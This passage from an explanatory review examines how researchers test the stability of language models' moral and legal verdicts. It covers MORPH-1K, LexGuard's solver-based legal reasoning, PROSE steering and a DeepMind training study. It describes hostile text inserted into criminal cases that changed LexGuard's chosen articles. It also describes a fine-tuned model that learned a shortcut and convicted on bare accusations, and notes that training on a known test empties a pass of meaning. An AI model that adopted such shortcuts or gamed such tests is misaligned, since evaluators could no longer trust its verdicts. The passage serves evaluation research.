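In July 2026, Kilov and colleagues, much the same team, published MORPH-1K, a larger test that does use paired versions, and its results were more favourable to the models. Its cases are built from a grid of moral concerns and social settings. The concerns are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, taken from moral foundations theory. Each has a positive and a negative pole, and the researchers used these ten poles both singly and in 40 pairs. The settings range from close relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The grid has 200 cells, with about five cases in each.

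GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short cases to fill the grid. A program scored them with a dictionary of more than 3,000 words rated for their association with each foundation, rejected 318 and selected 1,000 of the rest. The researchers then added three kinds of distraction:

- **Emotional stories:** One of the short texts from Shaw and colleagues' study came before the case.
- **Chat history:** An unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot came before the case.
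- **Irrelevant details:** GPT-5.4 added details to the case itself.

The stories and chats are separate from the case, so they are fairly easy to defend as irrelevant. Details inside the case are riskier, and the researchers used two checks on them. A word-list rule accepted an edited case only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words was lower than in the original. GPT-5.4 then made a second edit, adding features that might matter morally in other circumstances. Two experts reviewed 30 edited cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

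Neither check is strong. Any long neutral addition lowers the ratio of moral words, even if it contains a material fact. The paper describes the word-list rule before the second edit, so the experts' review of a sample may be the only check on the more dangerous additions. Even if the experts had approved all 30 edits, the true share of invalid edits could be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

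Readers could dispute whether the edits in one of the paper's own examples are irrelevant. Anika's family divides the care of its ageing relatives each year, and she wants to pay an agency instead. The edited version adds that Anika "works as a nurse". A reader might think that her training makes her better placed to help than her relatives, or that someone who cares for patients all day has a stronger claim to be excused at home. The edited version also adds "a soft sigh from her mother", which could be incidental or a sign that the proposal hurts her.

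Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers compared the lists using an embedding model, which turns texts into numbers that are similar when the texts have related meanings. They matched each feature in one list with its closest counterpart in the other and averaged the similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models.

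The researchers set a threshold for each model by comparing its lists for pairs of unrelated cases. These pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Every model's average score was well above its threshold under every kind of distraction. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, scored at or below the typical threshold in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

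Passing that threshold shows only that the two lists have more in common than lists for unrelated cases do. Suppose half the features in one list exactly matched features in the other, and the rest matched no better than features of unrelated cases, at about 0.61. The average would be 0.80, the same as the lowest score in the study. Real matches usually differ in wording and score below 1, so the models probably preserved more than half of their features. But a list could easily lose one decisive feature and still score above the threshold. The paper also sets no upper benchmark, such as the similarity between two sets of answers to the same unedited case, which would show how much of the remaining difference was noise.

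The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and distraction. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in how finely the models divided the same content, but acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral shift.

MORPH-1K measures the features a model names, not its verdicts. A model could list Nadia's lie and her kind purpose for both versions of her story, but give the lie more weight in one and so flip its verdict. The high similarity scores therefore don't contradict the flip rates found in studies of verdicts.

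They don't clearly contradict Kilov and colleagues' 2025 results either. The later study used newer models with high reasoning effort, and compared each model with itself instead of with people. Its cases also included more cues. Anika's story ends by stating the question she has to decide, and that statement remained in the edited version because GPT-5.4 was told to leave the existing wording alone. The 2025 experiment deliberately removed such cues.

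### Whether relevance can be settled in advance

Checking would take much less work if investigators could certify whole categories of edit, such as changes to the weather, jobs or names, as irrelevant in every case. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has given the best-known argument against this. He holds that reasons are holistic, meaning that a reason for a conclusion in one case may be no reason, or a reason for the opposite conclusion, in another. For example, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

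Dancy also distinguishes features that give a reason from features that allow another feature to count as a reason. A promise gives a reason to act. If someone extracted the promise by force, that is not itself a reason to refuse, but it stops the promise from counting. So an edit can be material without adding a reason. If Nadia's flatmate had asked her the week before to keep all bad news from him until after his exam, his request would not show that the lie did any good, but it might weaken the usual objection to lying, because he had agreed in advance not to be told.

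If Dancy is right, an edit that was irrelevant in one case has to be checked again in the next. Combinations of edits need checking too. Adding either that the flatmate is hard of hearing or that a loud radio was playing leaves Nadia's lie intact, but adding both suggests he may never have heard her. A search that adds edits one after another must therefore validate the whole combined text, even if the validator has already approved each edit separately.

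Holism is controversial. Even if it is true, it does not imply that every feature matters in every case, so a clear sky can still be irrelevant to Nadia's lie. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that holism is also compatible with general moral principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. A tester could use such a principle to validate edits, but there is no agreed list of moral principles with all their conditions.

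Criminal law comes closer to providing one, because a statute fixes the elements of an offence before any case arises. A court doesn't have to decide afresh whether the colour of the bicycle Tomas took matters to his guilt. This is a good reply to holism when the question is narrow and the case states the facts as settled.

The reply is weaker when an element is vague. Whether a driver took "reasonable care" depends on the rain, the light, the traffic and many other details, so applying that element still requires case-by-case judgment. Facts outside the elements can also matter as evidence. "It was a fine day" has no bearing on what counts as theft, but it would matter if the case turned on whether a witness across the street could see Tomas's face. Validating an edit therefore requires knowing whether the model is judging established facts or deciding what happened.

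### Three disputed edits

The difference between moral reasons and legal elements helps to sort edits that investigators have treated as irrelevant, or might be tempted to.

| Edit | Is the person to blame? | Which offence did they commit? | How severe should the sentence be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of similar past behaviour | May matter | Usually irrelevant | Often matters |
| Removal of remorse | May matter | Usually irrelevant | Often matters |
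| Invented background, such as a job | Depends on the case | Irrelevant unless the offence or a duty depends on it | May matter |

An edit in which the narrator admits to having reacted the same way before adds no direct information about the latest incident. But the admission may show that the narrator knew how much the reaction would hurt, which bears on blame. It may also change what readers think of the narrator, and forum users who are asked whether someone is "the asshole" may judge character as well as conduct. An investigator could use this edit when asking whether one act was permissible, but should not count it as irrelevant to blame in general.

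**Remorse.** Regret after an act cannot change whether the act was wrong. It may still affect how harshly others should judge the person, especially if it led them to apologize or make amends. Deleting "I felt bad for blowing up" is therefore defensible as an irrelevant edit when the verdict is about the act, but doubtful when it is about the person.

Invented background details, such as a job, a family history or a favourite hobby, often seem irrelevant but can matter in some cases. Anika's work as a nurse would be irrelevant to a dispute over a parking space, but may well be relevant to one over who should care for the elderly. In law, a nurse who neglects a patient may have breached a professional duty that a stranger does not have. Background details are safest when the investigator chooses them for each case and checks that they give no one extra knowledge, power, need or responsibility.

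Investigators can leave some disputes about relevance unresolved and report the flip rate with and without the disputed edits. This shows readers how much the conclusion depends on those edits. If the rate hardly changes, the disagreement matters little to that result.

### How invalid edits inflate a flip rate

A small share of invalid edits can supply a large share of the flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit of 100 edits, which found none that changed the core conflict, still leaves room for an error rate of about 3%. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. If all of the invalid edits were surface-type edits that flipped the verdict, they would account for

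3% / 7.5% = 40%

of the flips. That is the worst case consistent with the audit. If invalid edits flipped only 60% of verdicts, the share would be 24%. The researchers could have lowered the limit by checking more edits. About 600 checks without a failure would bring it down to 0.5%, and the worst-case share of flips to about 7%.

Even when a validator appears to work well, a noticeable share of the edits it accepts can be invalid. Suppose one in five proposed edits is material, and the validator rejects three-quarters of these and accepts 98% of the irrelevant ones. About 6% of the edits it accepts will be invalid.

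Let *i* be that share, *a* the flip rate of invalid edits and *b* the flip rate of valid ones. The share of all flips that come from invalid edits is

*ia* / (*ia* + (1 − *i*)*b*).

Suppose 6% of edits are invalid (*i*), 60% of invalid edits flip the verdict (*a*), and 5% of valid edits flip it (*b*). In every 100 edits, invalid ones cause 3.6 flips and valid ones cause 4.7, so invalid edits cause 43% of the flips. The measured flip rate is 8.3%, which overstates the model's true instability of 5% by two-thirds, even though 94% of the edits are valid.

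Reviewing a random sample of flips, rather than of all edits, gives a much more precise correction to the flip rate. With the same numbers as above, 100 randomly chosen edits would include about six invalid ones, whereas 100 randomly chosen flips would include about 43. The reviewers should also see some edits that had no effect, mixed in at random, so that they can't infer from an edit's presence in the sample that it changed a verdict. Cho and colleagues drew their hand-checked sample entirely from violations, which made it informative about false alarms but also meant the reviewers could tell that every edit had made a difference.

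### Why search makes the problem worse

Unlike a fixed test, a search selects the edits with the largest effects on the verdict. Material edits tend to have large effects because a competent model should respond to them, so any that the validator wrongly passes as irrelevant will be overrepresented in the search results.

The table continues the example above. It assumes that edits flip verdicts independently of one another. It also assumes that invalid edits that flip the verdict move the model's probability further than valid ones do, so the search selects an invalid edit whenever it finds one that flips the verdict.

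| Accepted edits tried per case | Cases with at least one flip | Share of reported flips that are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 43% |
| 5 | 35% | 48% |
| 20 | 82% | 63% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 97% |

The validator is equally accurate in every row. With 100 attempts, the search reports a flip on almost every case, but almost none of these flips are evidence of an error, even though most would recur in fresh runs.

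An adaptive search can distort the results more than this calculation suggests, because it doesn't draw its edits at random. If the proposer is shown which accepted edits worked best, it will write more like them, including some that worked only because the validator missed a relevant change. With a similarity limit of 0.5, the search will move towards substitutes that only just pass. With a word-list rule, it will move towards material facts stated in neutral language. Selecting edits by score produces these effects even without any intent on the proposer's part.

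The effect appeared at a modest scale in the LEVER experiments, where 10 of the 75 successful versions failed the later independent check even though the search's own checker had approved every comment.

A second validator that the search never uses is more useful than a stricter version of the first, because the search can't adapt to it. Two language models may still make the same mistakes, however. For moral and legal cases, people should do the final check, using a precise question and the full combined text, and they should check every flip that the investigator intends to report as an error. It is also safer to restrict the search to edits whose irrelevance few people would dispute, such as reversing the order of two parties' arguments, even if those edits flip fewer verdicts.

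## Making models stable, and whether stable verdicts are better ones

A developer who knows which edits flip a model's verdicts can train the model on edited cases, use explicit rules for part of the decision, or send unstable cases to a person. In earlier work, training small classifiers on court cases edited to fool them raised their accuracy under such attacks, but prompts that made a model follow one consistency rule did not reliably help it follow others.

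### Deciding through explicit rules

A statute that never mentions colour applies in the same way to the theft of a green bicycle and the theft of a blue one. LexGuard, the repair system that Chen and colleagues built alongside their suite of edited Chinese criminal cases, relies on this. It uses language models to read the case and applies the law with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

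1. Before any case arrives, language models translate statutes and judicial interpretations into formal conditions. An article's general condition covers matters such as who can commit the offence and by what conduct. Each clause adds conditions on intent, harm, amounts and exceptions. If all of them hold, a range of penalties follows. Automatic checks look for contradictory rules and try the rules on known cases.
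2. A prosecution agent and a defence agent, both language models, read the case separately. Each lists the facts and proposes articles that may apply.
3. A language model converts the two lists into values that the rules can use, such as "selling" for the action and "small" for the quantity.
4. The solver discards every proposed article whose conditions the facts do not meet. If the facts or proposals conflict, it identifies the conflict and the system rereads the case.
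5. A language model writes up the remaining articles and penalties as a judgment.

If *E* stands for the steps that extract facts and propose articles, and *S* for the solver, the outcome for a case *x* is *S(E(x))*. An irrelevant edit *t* cannot change that outcome as long as *E(t(x)) = E(x)*. The rules have no variables for wealth or sex, but nothing guarantees that an edit leaves the output of *E* unchanged. The sentence "A law student thought that Tomas had committed fraud" matches no condition in the law, yet it could lead an agent to record that Tomas deceived the owner.

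LexGuard uses GPT-5.2 as its language model, so comparing it with GPT-5.2 alone measures what LexGuard's procedure adds. The second row of the table uses the most likely interpretation of the paper's "statute correctness" score.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after material edits | 0.743 | 0.835 |
| Average score after irrelevant edits | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Same articles with and without hostile text | 5.7% | 26.0% |
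| Originally correct answers that hostile text made wrong | 56% | 50% |

LexGuard did better on both kinds of edit, so it did not gain stability by becoming rigid. Hostile text still changed its set of articles in 74% of pairs.

The system's advantage seems to come from the solver. Chen and colleagues tested the choice of specific offences on unedited court cases, using F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly added articles. The full system scored 79.0, GPT-5.2 alone scored 69.9, and the agents without the solver scored 61.0.

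The samples are small. A breakdown of the results on factual edits covers at most 296 of the suite's 8,000 pairs, and LexGuard failed to return a result for about 12% of them. The averages in that breakdown exclude the failures, which makes LexGuard look better than it is if the failures were the harder cases. One headline figure also conflicts with the paper's breakdown by type of attack. Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard was right both before and after the hostile text on 15.7% of pairs, but in the breakdown it was right on at most 11.4% of the unedited cases for any type of attack.

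### How a wrong fact gets past the solver

In the paper's worked example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. According to the case text, he had a history of administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment, the police arrested him, and he confessed. Both agents reported, without support from the text, that he had turned himself in and had earlier convictions.

The solver took both claims as facts. It applied the article on repeat offenders, which calls for a heavier sentence, and the article on surrender and confession, which allows a lighter one. The two agents had made the same mistakes, so the solver had no conflict to detect. Its logic was sound, but nothing in the case supported the finding that he was a repeat offender.

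Some of the published prompts make such errors more likely. One has the model choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing, so the solver can receive a guess as an established fact. Another, meant for the defence agent's choice of statutes, includes an instruction to support the prosecution. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, the defence and prosecution agents were less opposed than the design requires.

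Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of extraction errors and note that the system does not cover case law or deliberately vague standards. It is therefore of little use in a case like Nadia's, which no statute governs.

### Training on edited cases

*PROSE* deals with models that keep a guilty verdict after a material edit has removed the grounds for it. Its training data began with 20,055 usable Chinese criminal cases, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash edited in stages. The model first removed any wording that gave away the outcome. It then planned one change that would defeat the charge, in one of these ways:

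- **Offence:** An element of the crime is missing.
- **Unlawfulness:** The person acted in self-defence or out of necessity.
- **Culpability:** The person was too young, was mentally incapable, or made an unavoidable mistake about the law.

The new fact had to fit the story. A claim of self-defence needed an attack that was under way at the time, and in a case with several criminal acts the change had to excuse all of them. The same model reviewed each result and could trigger up to two rewrites.

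Eight graduate students of criminal law then checked the 12,564 remaining pairs, with two students reading each pair independently. A law professor settled the 1,492 disagreements. The review removed 1,086 pairs and left 11,478, covering 261 charges. The students agreed on 88% of pairs, but chance agreement would also be high because they kept most pairs. Two reviewers who each rejected one pair in ten at random would agree 82% of the time.

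The most direct way to use such pairs is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples with the correct answers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on both members of 9,181 pairs. The model then gave the right verdict on about 99% of unseen cases from the same process.

They next rewrote 1,150 test cases in which the charge was established, varying how many of the facts remained. At the lowest level, the text stated only that the defendant was accused of the crime. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3-8B found the charge established.

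| Version of the model | Accusation only | Some of the facts | All of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| PROSE | 10.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| All scores lowered equally | 0.2% | 34.8% | 69.4% |

The fine-tuned model treated every bare accusation as proof, probably because the innocent versions in its training data usually contained a fact that defeated the charge, such as an attack or a psychiatric report. The model could score well by looking for such a fact and convicting whenever it found none. *PROSE* similarly suggests that the model learned a shortcut from how the pairs were made.

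The PROSE method changes the model more selectively. A language model turns each text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for pairs of cases that the model already judged correctly to find the direction from "established" to "not established". Shifting a wrongly judged case's activations in this direction often corrected the verdict, but the same shift also weakened the correct guilty verdict on the other case in the pair.

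PROSE therefore reduces the part of the push that most affects well-founded guilty verdicts, then, for each training case, looks for a small push that is enough. Finally, it calculates a lasting change to one layer to reproduce these pushes, with a penalty for disturbing verdicts that were already right. The edited model runs as quickly as before.

On test pairs where the original Qwen model had found both versions guilty, PROSE corrected the unfounded verdict 85.3% of the time. It both corrected that verdict and kept the well-founded one in 76.3% of the pairs. The rate of doing both was 62.2% for GLM-4-9B, another small model.

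Making a model more lenient in every case would also correct many unfounded verdicts. As a control, the researchers lowered all of a model's scores equally until this corrected as many verdicts as PROSE did. The control overturned 17.5% of Qwen's correct guilty verdicts and 24.3% of GLM's, while PROSE overturned 8.5% and 7.1%. PROSE thus made the models respond better to the facts, although it also produced some new wrongful acquittals.

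Even with PROSE, Qwen still made many errors in tests on two other collections of cases, finding the charge established in 46% and 50% of the texts that did not support it. Half of these texts were bare accusations, and the other half lacked one decisive fact. If Qwen rejected most of the bare accusations, as it did in the earlier test, it must have accepted most of those missing the decisive fact.

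### Sending unstable cases to a person

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use instability as a warning. The system would judge several versions of each case with irrelevant edits and pass the case to a person if the verdicts differed. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, verdicts flipped most often in cases where the model gave varying answers to the unedited original, so rerunning the original would be a quick first check.

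Suppose a model judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its verdict is unstable on 40 of the wrong cases and 90 of the right ones. If every unstable case goes to a person for review, that person receives 130 cases and can correct at most 40 errors, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 6%. The other 60 errors are stable, so they are never reviewed. The fine-tuned Qwen model would be an extreme case, because it convicted on every bare accusation and so would have sent none of them for review.

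Referring closely balanced cases to a person has a separate benefit, because the person can take responsibility for a choice that the model would make arbitrarily. *PROSE* calls for qualified legal oversight of any real use, but neither it nor Chen and colleagues test a referral system. How many errors such a system would catch depends on how often wrong verdicts are also unstable.

### Better arguments and steadier verdicts

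A model can become more stable even when nobody trains it on flips. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small version of Gemma 4 to find out whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well.

The researchers took moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A larger Gemma model expressed the two competing duties in each dilemma as logical formulas, and a solver checked that no action could satisfy both. This left 156 dilemmas, which the researchers posed under each of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism.

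For each prompt, the small model wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared the quality of reasoning and presentation in all 28 pairs of arguments, with each pair in both orders. A preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners. No step checked whether an argument's conclusion was right.

| Test | Before training | After training |
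|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and less sensitive to order, but it was just as likely to side with whoever told the story and slightly more likely to accept the assumptions built into a question. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

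Siding with both narrators is also inconsistent, because the model gives opposite verdicts on the same conflict. The training therefore improved one kind of stability and left another almost unchanged. The gain in order invariance also depended on the task. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

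Some of the other evidence is weaker. The rise in accepted framing also appeared when a larger model did the grading, but the rates were then 54.3% and 58.6%, so the true level is very uncertain. The fall on fables was 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8), and picking a fable's moral tests reading comprehension as well as moral judgment. The researchers used one small model and trained each version once. Models trained on two variants of the method, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also rewarded written reasoning, kept the gain in order invariance and were more likely than the main version to side with the narrator.

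### Stability as evidence of good judgment

Except in closely balanced cases, principled judgment requires stability. But stability is far from sufficient, because a judge can be perfectly stable and still be biased or give the same verdict in every case. For example, a model that refuses bail to everyone under 25 can pass any stability test that doesn't change the defendant's age.

Training on a known test makes a pass even less informative. Suppose that before training, 95% of principled models and 20% of unprincipled ones would pass a stability test. If a model is equally likely to be either, a pass raises the chance that it is principled from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If developers then train on the test until 99% of principled models and 90% of unprincipled ones pass, a pass raises that chance only to 52%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues similarly warn that consistency checks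 would hide their trained model's faults.

One reply is that testers can restore some of the evidence by using types of edit that the developers did not train on. A model that has only memorised the effect of particular edits should fail on these. Testers can also pair irrelevant edits with material ones that should change the verdict, so that a model with a fixed verdict cannot pass.

The *PROSE* results support the first half of this reply more than the second. Material pairs alone did not reveal the fault in the fine-tuned Qwen model, which judged about 99% of the unseen cases correctly because the testers had made them in the same way as the training cases. The fault appeared only when the researchers removed facts instead of adding or altering them. New examples of a familiar edit are therefore a weaker test than a new type of edit. In the DeepMind study, too, a test of order alone would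 have missed the model's tendency to side with the narrator.

These studies support the claim that unfamiliar tests catch bad judges more strongly than the claim that judges who pass them are good. PROSE only partly passed. LexGuard improved on both material and irrelevant edits without being trained on them, but the samples were small and most of its answers still changed under hostile text. The most direct test of the reply would be to train a model on some types of irrelevant edit, then test it on other types together with material edits. None of the three studies does this.

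Moral cases pose a further difficulty because each version in a material pair needs a correct answer. Criminal-law specialists could supply those answers for *PROSE*, but no comparable authority exists for Nadia's lie. A tester can still require that a worse motive never reduces the blame, much as the 2023 bail test required that a worse record never helped a defendant, but a model that judges every lie too harshly would also pass.
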